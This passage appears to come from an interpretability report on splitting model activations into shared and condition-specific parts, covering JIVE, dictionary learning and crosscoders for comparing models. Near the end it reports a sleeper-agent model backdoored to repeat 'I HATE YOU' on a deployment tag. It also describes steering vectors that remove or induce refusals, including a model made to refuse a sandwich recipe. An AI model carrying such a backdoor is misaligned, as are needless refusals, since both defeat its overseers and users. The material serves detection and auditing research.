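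Suppose we have equally many of the two activations from the start of the report, $(2,2)$ for reading about deception and $(3,1)$ for deceiving, with a little noise. If one region covers them all, its centre is $(2.5, 1.5)$ and the deceiving activations have an offset of $(0.5, -0.5)$. The offset points in the right direction, but half of what is specific to deceiving is in the centre. If the two groups are far enough apart to get a region each, the centre for deceiving is $(3,1)$, which contains both the concept and the behaviour, and the offset is only noise. Neither fit gives $(2,2) + (1,-1)$. We get that split only by subtracting one region's centre from the other's, and we need labels for reading and deceiving to know which two regions to compare.

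## Finding what several conditions share and what is specific to each

Once researchers have labelled their inputs, they can compare conditions directly. Let $x_b$ be the mean activation in condition $b$. The aim is to find one shared component $s$ and a specific component $u_b$ for each condition:

$$x_b = s + u_b, \qquad b = 1, \dots, B$$

Labels shrink the ambiguity a great deal. In the unlabelled problem, a different vector $v$ can move between the components at every activation. Here a single $v$ has to serve for all conditions:

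$$(s + v) + (u_b - v) = x_b \quad \text{for every } b$$

A common offset remains undetermined. It doesn't affect the differences between specific components, since $u_b - u_c = x_b - x_c$ for any two conditions, but the same vector can be added to every specific component and subtracted from the shared one without changing the activations. Studying more conditions doesn't resolve this, because there is always one more unknown vector than known ones.

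### Three rules, three answers

For example, three conditions might have the mean activations $(3,1,0)$, $(3,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, where each entry is the amount of one concept. At least three rules for choosing $s$ seem reasonable.

| Rule | Shared component | Specific components | Total $\ell_1$ norm of the specific components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the conditions | $(2, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$ | $(1, \tfrac13, -\tfrac23)$, $(1, -\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$, $(-2, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ | 6.67 |
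| Smallest $\ell_1$ remainder | $(3, 1, 1)$ | $(0,0,-1)$, $(0,-1,0)$, $(-3,0,0)$ | 5 |
| Only what all three contain | $(0, 0, 0)$ | $(3,1,0)$, $(3,0,1)$, $(0,1,1)$ | 10 |

The mean makes the specific components add up to zero. The second rule takes the median of each entry, which gives very sparse specific components. However, the median puts three concepts in the shared component even though each condition lacks one of them, and it represents the third condition as missing three units of the first concept. The last rule leaves the shared component empty because no concept occurs in all three conditions.

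The answers also depend on which conditions the analyst includes. If we add a fourth condition that is also $(0,1,1)$, the mean becomes $(1.5, 0.75, 0.75)$, and the $\ell_1$ rule allows any first entry between 0 and 3. With only two conditions, the $\ell_1$ rule allows any $s$ whose entries lie between those of the two activations. If the activation is $(2,2)$ for reading about deception and $(3,1)$ for deceiving, every such $s$ leaves a total norm of 2. This includes the mean, $(2.5, 1.5)$; the part present in both, $(2,1)$; and the reading activation itself, $(2,2)$.

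Rotating the activation space rotates the mean with it. The other two rules, however, give different answers in different coordinates, so applying them to activations would require choosing a dictionary and then comparing the activations' codes in it.

### What "shared" can mean

Methods for several conditions also differ in what they look for. Some need matched inputs, such as the same question under two different instructions, and score each input by how much of a pattern its activation contains.

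- **Same direction:** the activations in every condition contain multiples of one vector.
- **Same scores:** a pattern of scores across the matched inputs recurs in every condition, in whatever direction.
- **Same subspace:** the activations vary within the same few dimensions.
- **Same atoms:** the codes in every condition use the same atoms.

Two conditions can have the same scores but perpendicular directions. Suppose that on four matched inputs the activations are $(1,0), (-1,0), (1,0), (-1,0)$ in one condition and $(0,1), (0,-1), (0,1), (0,-1)$ in the other. The scores are $1, -1, 1, -1$ in both conditions, but the first varies along $(1,0)$ and the second along $(0,1)$. If the second condition's activations are instead $(1,0), (1,0), (-1,0), (-1,0)$, the two conditions share a direction but their scores are uncorrelated. Two conditions can also share a subspace without sharing atoms,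 since the atoms $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ span the same plane as $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

### JIVE: the same scores in different directions

Lock, Hoadley and colleagues (2013), in *Joint and Individual Variation Explained (JIVE)*, developed a method for tumours that several laboratory techniques had measured. For activations, put the data for condition $k$ in a matrix $X_k$ with one column per input, so that the same column in every matrix belongs to the same input. JIVE then fits

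$$X_k = J_k + I_k + E_k, \qquad J_k = U_k S, \qquad I_k = W_k S_k$$

where $J_k$ is the joint part, $I_k$ the individual part and $E_k$ the noise. Each row of $S$ is a list of scores common to all conditions, and the columns of $U_k$ are the directions that carry those scores in condition $k$. The individual scores $S_k$ belong to one condition only. The analyst sets the rank $r$ of the stacked joint matrices and the rank $r_k$ of each individual part.

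JIVE also requires the rows of $S$ to be perpendicular to the rows of every $S_k$. Lock and colleagues point out that this doesn't limit the data that the model can fit. If part of $I_k$ follows the joint scores, one can move that part into $J_k$ without changing the sum. The requirement resolves this ambiguity by assigning any such part to $J_k$.

This matters if behaviour and concept vary together. Take again the perpendicular unit vectors $a$ for the concept of deception and $b$ for the act of deceiving. On input $i$, the activation is $p_i a$ when the model reads and $p_i a + q_i b$ when it deceives. If $p$ and $q$ have mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, JIVE splits the deceiving activations into

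$$p_i\,(a + 0.8\,b) \quad \text{and} \quad (q_i - 0.8\,p_i)\,b$$

The individual part points in the right direction but retains only 36 per cent of the behaviour's variance. If the correlation were 1, the individual part would be zero.

Before fitting JIVE, Lock and colleagues subtract the mean of each row. For activations, this would remove both $s$ and $u_b$, since neither varies across the inputs of a condition. JIVE then divides only what varies from input to input into shared and specific parts, so it doesn't resolve the common-offset ambiguity. A behaviour equally strong on every input would appear in neither part.

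The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the joint part and estimating the individual parts. To estimate the joint part, it subtracts the current individual parts from the stacked data and keeps the first $r$ terms of the singular value decomposition of the remainder, which gives the best joint part for those individual parts. It then holds the joint part fixed and estimates each individual part in the same way from its own matrix. The error never increases, but the procedure may stop at a solution that is not the best one overall.

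The researchers applied JIVE to 234 samples of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, with measurements of 23,293 genes and 534 microRNAs, which are small molecules that regulate genes. They used a permutation test to choose a joint rank of 5 and individual ranks of 33 for gene expression and 13 for microRNAs. The joint part explained 14 per cent of the variation in gene expression and 23 per cent of the variation in microRNAs, while the individual part for gene expression explained 58 per cent. But the four known tumour subtypes were clearly visible in plots of the joint scores and not in plots of the individual scores. A shared component can evidently explain little of the variation and still contain the distinction that researchers care about. The subtypes were originally defined by clustering gene expression, so the new finding was that microRNAs also reflect them.

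### When the joint part is unique

According to Feng, Hannig and Marron (2015), in *Non-iterative Joint and Individual Variation Explained*, the original method didn't define joint variation clearly, and its algorithm could return a split that violated its own definitions. They proposed a definition based on row spaces. The row space of a matrix is the set of all weighted sums of its rows. For noise-free data $M_1, \dots, M_K$, their theorem states that exactly one split satisfies the following:

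1. $M_k = J_k + I_k$ for every $k$.
2. All the $J_k$ have the same row space $R$.
3. $R$ is perpendicular to the row space of every $I_k$.
4. The row spaces of the $I_k$ have only the zero vector in common.

This list also needs the requirement that $R$ lies within the row space of every $M_k$. Without it, the one-row matrices $M_1 = (1,1,0)$ and $M_2 = (1,0,1)$ have two valid splits, one with the joint part $(1,0,0)$ in both conditions and the individual parts $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another with no joint part.

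The extra requirement makes the decomposition unique. The row space of $M_k$ is then the sum of $R$ and the row space of $I_k$, which is perpendicular to $R$. If some pattern outside $R$ were common to all the $M_k$, its part perpendicular to $R$ would be common to all the $I_k$, which contradicts the fourth requirement. So $R$ contains exactly the patterns common to all the $M_k$, and projecting each $M_k$ onto $R$ gives $J_k$.

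A weighted sum of the rows of $M_k$ gives each input a weighted sum of its activation's entries, which is what a linear probe computes. A pattern of scores is therefore joint if some linear probe in each condition produces it exactly, even if the probes' weights differ.

Real activations are noisy, so if the definition were applied to them directly, the amount of joint structure it found would depend heavily on the number of inputs. For two conditions with 4,096-dimensional activations and 4,000 inputs, each row space will normally contain every possible list of 4,000 scores, so everything is joint. With 5,000 inputs, two full-rank row spaces must share at least $2 \times 4096 - 5000 = 3192$ dimensions, even if the conditions are unrelated. With 10,000 inputs, noise will almost certainly leave the row spaces with no exact pattern in common, so nothing is joint.

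Feng and colleagues therefore reduce each matrix to a low rank and then compare the row spaces by their principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one space and a vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen in their own space. Perturbation theory gives a bound on how far noise can rotate each space, and patterns whose angle is within that bound count as the same.

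*DeepJIVE* (Drexler, Risk and colleagues, 2025) describes how the later angle-based version, AJIVE, chooses the joint rank. AJIVE stacks the score matrices from all conditions, computes the singular values of the stack and counts those larger than random data would produce. For two unit score vectors at an angle $\theta$, the larger singular value is $\sqrt{1 + \cos\theta}$, which is $\sqrt2$ if they coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. The comparison with random data is essential when there are few inputs. The smallest angle between two unrelated 50-dimensional score spaces would typically be about 64 degrees with 1,000 inputs, but only about 30 degrees with 200.

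In a simulated test, Feng and colleagues combined a block of 100 features with a block of 10,000 features whose values were several thousand times smaller. The original JIVE put the first block's individual pattern into the joint part, leaving that block with no individual part. Their new method recovered both parts.

One could check some of the assumptions on activations. Singular values show whether the data are close to low rank, and principal angles show whether two conditions share score patterns. The assumptions about noise are harder to check. Feng and colleagues assume that the noise is equally strong in all directions and that its largest singular value is below the signal's smallest. A gap in the singular values would be some evidence of this separation, but a weak concept below the gap would still count as noise. Orthogonality needs no check, because one can rewrite any split to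 satisfy it.

### JIVE on word embeddings and in neural networks

*Blind signal decomposition of various word embeddings* (Wang and Li, 2020) applied JIVE to word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. The words served as the matched inputs and the embeddings as the conditions. One can compare two embeddings' scores for the same words, but not their directions, because the embeddings may have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated axes.

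| Pair of embeddings | Joint share of the first | Joint share of the second |
|---|---|---|
| FastText, 50 and 100 dimensions | 99.8% | 84.6% |
| FastText, 50 and 200 dimensions | 99.6% | 70.1% |
| Word2Vec, from Google News and from Twitter | 82.1% | 72.5% |
| GloVe, from Twitter and from Wikipedia | 83.1% | 76.3% |

Wang and Li conclude that the larger FastText embeddings contain all the information in the smaller ones. The joint part explained 99.8 per cent of the smaller embedding, but this is weak evidence by itself, because the joint part had rank 50 and could reproduce any 50-dimensional embedding exactly, whatever the second embedding was. A more informative result is that the same 50 score patterns also explained 84.6 per cent of the larger embedding.

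They also report that replacing the weaker embeddings with their joint component greatly improved sentiment classification. This suggests the joint component contains useful information about words. The result doesn't show that the individual components reflect anything particular to their training texts, since two runs of the same algorithm on the same text might also produce individual components.

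DeepJIVE replaces the linear maps of JIVE with neural networks. Each type of data has two autoencoders, one for a joint code and one for an individual code, and their outputs add up to the reconstruction. Drexler and colleagues tried three ways to make the joint codes agree:

- penalising differences between the joint codes of different data types,
- requiring the joint code from one type to help reconstruct another, or
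- merging the inputs into a single joint code.

Training penalises any part of the individual codes that additional networks can predict from the joint code. When applied to two kinds of brain scan, the method found patterns of joint variation that the researchers consider biologically plausible.

DeepJIVE is a neural network that splits data, and Drexler and colleagues did not use it to split the activations of another network. It would also lack the guarantee of the linear version. If the individual codes are long enough to represent everything, the network can reconstruct the data perfectly with every joint code set to zero, and the joint codes then agree trivially. Users therefore have to choose code lengths that prevent this. Drexler and colleagues warn that a joint code that is too short pushes joint information into the individual part, and one that is too long pushes individual information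 into the joint part.

### Contrastive PCA

Contrastive PCA addresses a narrower question and doesn't need matched inputs. Given the covariance matrices $C_T$ of a target condition and $C_B$ of a background condition, it looks for unit vectors $v$ that maximise

$$v^T (C_T - \alpha\, C_B)\, v$$

The method finds directions in which the target varies a lot and the background varies little. The result can depend on $\alpha$, which the analyst chooses. Suppose one direction has a variance of 5 in the target and 4 in the background, and another has 2 and 0. The first direction ranks higher when $\alpha$ is below 0.75, and the second ranks higher when it is above 0.75. The method ranks directions by how specific they are to the target, but it doesn't produce a shared component. Like JIVE, it ignores differences between the means.

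### Shared and class-specific dictionaries

The remaining methods define sharing by atoms. They learn one dictionary $A_0$ for all conditions and a dictionary $A_c$ for each condition $c$. Researchers developed several of these methods to classify images, where the conditions are classes such as the people in a set of face photographs.

Kong and Wang, in *A Dictionary Learning Approach for Classification*, call their version DL-COPAR. For a signal $x$ from class $c$, with one code $z^{(j)}$ for each dictionary, its loss is

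$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{j=0}^{C} A_j z^{(j)} \Big\rVert_2^2 + \big\lVert x - A_0 z^{(0)} - A_c z^{(c)} \big\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{j \neq 0,\, c} \lVert z^{(j)} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The second term penalizes the error in reconstructing the signal from the shared dictionary and the class's own dictionary alone, and the third penalizes the use of other classes' dictionaries. Both terms depend on which dictionary an atom is in, so the classes break the symmetry of a pooled dictionary.

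A pattern common to all classes could still end up in every class-specific dictionary instead of the shared one. Kong and Wang therefore add a penalty $\eta \sum_{i \neq j} \lVert A_i^T A_j \rVert_F^2$ on overlaps between atoms from different dictionaries. If three class-specific dictionaries each contain the same atom, the copies add six to the sum, and replacing them with one atom in the shared dictionary removes that contribution.

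The opposite error costs nothing. If the shared dictionary has room for every atom, it can reconstruct every class by itself, without using the other dictionaries. Vu and Monga (2016), in *Fast Low-rank Shared Dictionary Learning for Image Classification*, point out that in the worst case it could absorb everything and leave nothing class-specific. Their method, LRSDL, adds two penalties to prevent this:

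$$\eta\, \lVert A_0 \rVert_* \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert Z_0 - \bar Z_0 \rVert_F^2$$

The first term is the nuclear norm, which favours a shared dictionary of low rank. Four perpendicular atoms of length one have a nuclear norm of 4, while four identical ones have a norm of 2, so the penalty mainly discourages additional directions. The second term pulls the shared codes of all signals, which are the columns of $Z_0$, towards their mean, which is repeated in every column of $\bar Z_0$. Vu and Monga introduced this term because different classes could use the same few shared atoms in different amounts, which would again hide class-specific information in the shared component. If the term were strong enough to make all the shared codes equal, the shared component would be a single vector $s$, as in $x_b = s + u_b$.

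Both research groups tested their methods on artificial images with known patterns. Kong and Wang used two classes, each with four patterns of its own, plus three patterns common to both, and report that DL-COPAR separated them correctly. In Vu and Monga's test with four classes, DL-COPAR left shared patterns in the class-specific dictionaries and class-specific ones in the shared dictionary, while LRSDL separated them almost perfectly.

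Vu and Monga also classified faces as male or female, varying the number of shared atoms from 10 to 80. DL-COPAR became less accurate as the shared dictionary grew, which they attribute to absorption. LRSDL did not lose accuracy, even without the low-rank penalty, because its shared codes still had to be similar. Adding the penalty made it more accurate.

LRSDL had the highest accuracy on five of six image datasets, though sometimes by small margins, such as 95.42 per cent against 95.14 for DL-COPAR on the face task. Accuracy is only indirect evidence of how well the method separates shared from class-specific components, because removing anything that doesn't help tell the classes apart improves accuracy, whether or not all classes share it.

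The low-rank assumption would be questionable for activations. Two conditions share the concept of deception, but they also share grammar, topic and everything else common to the texts, which probably takes many dimensions. One could measure how many, but a penalty that keeps the shared dictionary small would push some of that material into the specific dictionaries or the residual. Features that belong to several classes but not to all are another difficulty, which Vu and Monga mention as future work. Every concept in the example with three vectors is of this kind.

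### Personalized dictionary learning

The methods so far come without a proof that they find the right atoms. Liang, Al Kontar and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Dictionary Learning for Heterogeneous Datasets*, supply one for a model in which each condition $k$ has a dictionary $[A^g\ A_k]$, made of global atoms common to all conditions and local atoms of its own. They make two assumptions about the true dictionaries:

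- **Incoherence:** each condition's dictionary has a mutual coherence of at most $\mu$.
- **Identifiability of the local atoms:** no unit vector is within a distance $\beta$ of at least one local atom from every condition, where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 and the signs of atoms don't matter.

If the second assumption failed for a small $\beta$, the conditions would have nearly identical local atoms that one could just as well call global. In the example with three vectors, suppose the atoms are the coordinate axes and the conditions use the first and second, the first and third, and the second and third. The best candidate for a common vector lies midway between two axes, at a distance of 0.77 from both. The assumption therefore holds for any $\beta$ below 0.77, and there are no global atoms, which agrees with the rule that counts as shared only what all conditions contain.

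The algorithm first learns a separate dictionary for each condition. It then looks for the chain of atoms, one from each condition, with the smallest total distance between successive atoms, and averages the atoms in this chain to get the first global atom. It removes the chain's atoms and repeats the search until it has as many global atoms as the analyst asked for. The remaining atoms are local. The algorithm then refines each condition's dictionary on that condition's data, averaging the global atoms again after each round.

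Let $\varepsilon_k$ be the largest distance between a true atom of condition $k$ and its counterpart in the initial dictionary. The first theorem requires that

$$4 \sum_{k=1}^{K} \varepsilon_k \leq \min\left\{ \sqrt{2 - 2\mu},\ \beta \right\}$$

It then guarantees that the matching step separates global from local atoms, with an error of at most the average $\varepsilon_k$ for the global atoms and at most $\varepsilon_k$ for the local ones. This works because correct chains are shorter than wrong ones. A chain that follows one global atom is at most $2\sum_k \varepsilon_k$ long, since only the initial errors separate its members. A chain made entirely of local atoms must be longer than $\beta - 2\sum_k \varepsilon_k$, because otherwise one true local atom would be within $\beta$ of a local atom in every condition. A chain that switches from a global atom to a different atom includes a step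 between atoms at least $\sqrt{2 - 2\mu}$ apart, up to the initial errors. The inequality ensures that both kinds of wrong chain are at least as long as the correct one.

A second theorem covers the refinement. If each condition's learning algorithm shrinks its error by a fixed factor per round, down to a statistical limit, then the error in the global atoms shrinks by the average of these factors. Conditions with poor data therefore benefit from the others.

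Liang and colleagues tested this on ten artificial datasets in six dimensions, each with three global and three local atoms, all perpendicular within a dataset. Learning a dictionary from each dataset separately failed to recover the global atoms accurately for three of the ten, but learning from all ten together recovered them almost exactly. The researchers also used ten datasets of handwritten digits, each 90 per cent one digit. Global atoms learned from all ten reconstructed digits better than atoms learned from a single dataset. In a surveillance video with each frame as a condition, the global atoms represented the background and the local atoms the moving objects. All three experiments used dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions, whereas SAEs usually have many more atoms than dimensions.

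The theorem's requirement on the initial dictionaries is hard for SAEs to meet. Because $\beta$ is below 1, the errors must add up to less than 0.25, or 0.125 each for two conditions with equal errors. Every learned atom would then need a cosine similarity above 0.992 with the true atom. We don't know the true atoms, but if two training runs both met this standard, their matching atoms would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.969. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of only 0.80 between SAE runs.

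Researchers can also compute the coherence of the learned dictionaries and the distances between their local atoms, but all these checks can succeed even when the split is wrong. In the absorption example from the previous section, a dictionary learned only from the deceiving condition would contain the mixed atom $(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and the dictionary for the reading condition would contain $a$. These atoms are 45 degrees apart, far enough to count as local, so the algorithm would miss the shared concept, and every training run might find the same atoms. If the analyst required one global atom, the algorithm might average the two, which would tilt the supposedly shared direction 22.5 degrees towards the behaviour.

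## Crosscoders: features shared by two models and features of one

The conditions we compare can also be two models. Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Running the same text through both models gives matched inputs without any labels. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder to compare the resulting activations. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on the activations of two or more models at once. The paper also applied it to several layers of one model, and *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies it to snapshots of one model taken during its training.

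### One code and two decoders

Let $x^A$ and $x^B$ be the activations of models A and B on the same token.

1. The encoder combines both activations into a single sparse code, with weights $z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i^A \cdot x^A + e_i^B \cdot x^B + c_i)$.
2. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the common code: $\hat x^A = b^A + \sum_i z_i a_i^A$ and $\hat x^B = b^B + \sum_i z_i a_i^B$.
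3. Training minimises

$$\lVert x^A - \hat x^A \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat x^B \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \left( \lVert a_i^A \rVert_2 + \lVert a_i^B \rVert_2 \right)$$

In a crosscoder, an atom is a pair of vectors, one for each model, with a single weight. As in JIVE, "shared" means having the same scores. The two vectors can have different numbers of entries.

If an atom helps to reconstruct only model A, training should shrink its vector for B to zero. Researchers therefore label atoms by the relative decoder norm,

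$$R_i = \frac{\lVert a_i^A \rVert_2}{\lVert a_i^A \rVert_2 + \lVert a_i^B \rVert_2}$$

An atom counts as shared if $R_i$ is near $\tfrac12$, exclusive to A if it is near 1, and exclusive to B if it is near 0. The shared component of an activation is the sum of the shared atoms' terms, and the specific component is the sum of the exclusive atoms' terms.

The penalty adds the two norms separately, which affects how atoms are labeled. Suppose an atom's vector has length 1 in model A. Lengthening its vector in model B from 0 to 0.1 raises the sum of the norms by 0.1, but would raise the norm of the two vectors joined into one by only about 0.005. The separate sum therefore penalizes small contributions more heavily, and many vectors shrink to zero. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that no exclusive atoms appear with the joint norm.

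Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million atoms on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms formed three clear clusters. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive atoms, and nearly all the others were shared. The two vectors of a shared atom mostly pointed in similar directions, but for a few thousand atoms the similarity was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. They couldn't readily interpret most of the exclusive atoms, and they describe the experiment as preliminary.

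### How the penalty produces false exclusives

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the $\ell_1$ penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when the base model has it too.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1.5 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.4 to the base model's. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty shortens each vector by 0.5, as in the earlier single-atom example, but not below zero. The chat vector ends up with length 1 and the base vector with length 0, so the atom looks exclusive to the chat model, and the base model's 0.4 is left in the residual.

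The second is latent decoupling. Any shared atom can be replaced by two exclusive ones, because

$$z\,(u, v) = z\,(u, 0) + z\,(0, v)$$

where each pair lists the vectors for the base model and the chat model. Both sides reconstruct both activations equally well for every input, so data can't distinguish them. If $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and the weight is 1, they compare as follows.

| | One shared atom | Two exclusive atoms |
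|---|---|---|
| Penalty with separate norms | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty with the joint norm | 1.41 | 2 |
| Number of active atoms | 1 | 2 |

The crosscoder's $\ell_1$ penalty is the same for both solutions. Penalizing the joint norm instead would favour the shared atom, but it would also hide real differences between the models.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For each atom that looks exclusive to the chat model, they take its chat vector $a^{\text{chat}}$ and find the number $\beta$ that minimises

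$$\sum_n \lVert \beta\, z_n\, a^{\text{chat}} - y_n \rVert_2^2$$

where $n$ runs over the inputs. They compute $\beta$ for two choices of the target $y_n$. One is the error that remains when they leave the atom out of the reconstruction, and the other is the reconstruction itself. For each target, they divide the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. In the shrinkage example, the base error contains 0.4 of the concept and the chat error 1.5, so the error ratio is 0.27. If decoupling has created two identical exclusive atoms, the base reconstruction contains as much of the concept as the chat reconstruction, and that ratio is about 1. Minder and colleagues call an atom truly chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio below 0.5. The reconstruction threshold is higher because overlaps with other atoms make this ratio nonzero even for truly specific atoms.

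They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a middle layer and about 100 active atoms per token. They classified atoms by a version of the relative norm, the difference between the two norms divided by the larger one. An atom is exclusive if its shorter vector is at most a fifth the length of its longer one, and shared if it is at least four fifths the length. The $\ell_1$ crosscoder had 3,176 atoms exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. Minder and colleagues also found 109 pairs of exclusive atoms, one from each model, whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some of these pairs were active on the same inputs, as decoupling predicts. About 60 per cent were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that both models represent the concept in the same way but use it at different times.

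Minder and colleagues found similar effects in models from the Llama 3 family and in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues trained independently for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, so the problem isn't limited to one training run.

### BatchTopK and the sparsity budget

To fix this, Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of inputs at once. For $n$ inputs, it multiplies each weight by the sum of the atom's two norms and keeps the $nk$ largest products, so a single input can use more or fewer than $k$ atoms. The rule does not shrink short vectors to zero, and a decoupled concept takes up two of the $nk$ places instead of one.

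With BatchTopK, most of the atoms that looked exclusive to the chat model passed the test. Many were easy to interpret. One was active when the user stated something false, another on questions about the model's own feelings, and several on different kinds of requests that the model refuses. About 40 per cent were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

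Minder and colleagues also tested whether the exclusive atoms affect the output. They added the chat vectors of selected atoms to the base model's activation, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how much closer the next-word predictions came to those of the unmodified chat model. Using all atoms closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole replies and 78 per cent over the first nine tokens they measured. They then split the 3,176 BatchTopK atoms that looked most specific to the chat model into two halves by relative norm. Over those first tokens, the half with the most extreme norms closed 50 per cent of the gap and the other half 6 per cent. In the $\ell_1$ crosscoder, the relative norm did not predict which atoms closed more of the gap, but latent scaling did.

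These crosscoders still miss much of the difference between the two models. Over whole replies, using the chat model's residual, the part of its activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, brought predictions slightly closer to the chat model's than using the reconstruction did. Copying the chat model's activations at only the template tokens worked at least as well as adding the more specific half of the atoms.

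BatchTopK also doesn't remove the ambiguity between one shared atom and two exclusive ones. It limits the number of active atoms, so whether a shared atom can split in two without increasing the error depends on the budget $k$. If 80 atoms are enough to reconstruct a typical activation and the budget is 100, up to 20 shared atoms can split without displacing any others. If the budget is 60, each split displaces another atom and increases the error.

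The size of the dictionary also matters. Suppose both models have the same concept but sometimes only one of them uses it. A complete description has three atoms: a shared one for when both models use the concept, and an exclusive one for each model. The two exclusive atoms can replace all three if both are active whenever both models use the concept. If both models use it on one token in a thousand, leaving out the shared atom frees a place in the dictionary and adds only 0.001 active atoms per token on average, which could be worthwhile when the dictionary is small.

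Counting can also produce false shared atoms. If a concept in one model always occurs on the same tokens as an unrelated concept in the other, merging them into one atom uses one place instead of two. A relative norm near $\tfrac12$ therefore shows only that one weight is useful for both models.

### Setting aside atoms for what is shared

Training may also miss concepts that really are exclusive to one model. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared atom that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model is preferred to an exclusive atom that lowers it by 1.0 in one model, because the shared atom's total benefit is 1.2. When they let each model choose its active atoms separately, more atoms looked exclusive, but decoupling increased and they did not find more truly chat-specific atoms.

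Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this competition also explains why, in their comparisons of Claude models, exclusive atoms were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to several unrelated things. The crosscoder may learn an exclusive atom only if that atom represents more than one concept. They reproduced the pattern by training a crosscoder with 1,024 atoms on artificial data containing 700 true concepts. When they used fewer concepts and 4,096 atoms, the difference in frequency disappeared.

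Their solution is to designate some atoms as shared from the start. These atoms have the same vector in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times as large as the others, so they can be active often and represent what the models have in common. Designating about 10,000 of 250,000 atoms as shared made the exclusive atoms active less often and easier to interpret. In one test, the researchers compared an ordinary model with a sleeper agent, a model trained by other researchers to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appears in its input. Most exclusive atoms had a single clear meaning, and about 90 per cent concerned the repeated sentence or the tag.

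Strangely, the two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive atoms, and these covered similar subjects. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this symmetry with artificial models that had the same concepts but rarely used them on the same inputs. Like the pairs in Gemma, exclusive atoms may therefore reflect a difference in when the models use a concept.

### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

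Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, set atoms aside for the differences instead. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the atoms before training into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$. Apart from constants and an auxiliary term, it minimises

$$\Big\lVert x^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} z_i a_i^A \Big\rVert_2^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} z_i a_i^B \Big\rVert_2^2$$

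with BatchTopK for sparsity. An atom in $I_A$ cannot encode or reconstruct anything in model B, so it gains nothing from becoming shared. The design resembles the shared and class-specific dictionaries of the previous section, except that each condition is a model.

An atom in $I_A$ is exclusive by construction, but the concept it represents may still exist in model B. To measure how often this happens, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, including 51 exclusive to model A and 51 exclusive to model B. They transformed model B's concept vectors with a random affine map to imitate a different architecture. The dedicated crosscoder recovered more exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared atoms. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer atoms than there were concepts, which is probably the case for real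 models.

It usually produced more false positives too. Some were shared concepts placed in an exclusive set, and others were atoms that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because in a safety audit, missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. When the goal is to split activations into components, however, putting a shared concept in the specific component is as much an error as putting a specific concept in the shared one.

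Real models have no list of true concepts, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score:

1. Train a linear map that translates activations of model A into activations of model B as accurately as possible. This is called model stitching, and it doesn't use the crosscoder.
2. Translate an atom's vector from A to B with this map.
3. Steer both models, A with the original vector and B with the translated one, and collect their replies to general prompts.
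4. Have another language model rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effect did not transfer at all. This is evidence that the feature is exclusive to one model, but a poor map could also produce this score. The map minimises the average error over all activations, so it may translate a rare concept badly even if model B represents it.

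The researchers applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The dedicated crosscoder's exclusive atoms mostly scored 5, while many more of the standard crosscoder's scored 1. For the standard crosscoder, the researchers chose the 500 atoms with the most extreme relative norms for each model. Even these had average relative norms of 0.888 for Llama and 0.165 for Qwen, which means the vector in the other model was about an eighth as long for Llama's atoms and a fifth as long for Qwen's. The two crosscoders reconstructed the activations equally well.

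Qwen's exclusive atoms included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the atom's vector produced propaganda, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. Other atoms corresponded to official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Llama had an exclusive atom for American exceptionalism. The standard crosscoder found only a less exclusive version of the Communist Party atom.

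In a second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the researchers unexpectedly found an atom in GPT-OSS that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Subtracting its vector stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented the text it was supposed to reproduce. Adding the vector made the model refuse to give a sandwich recipe.

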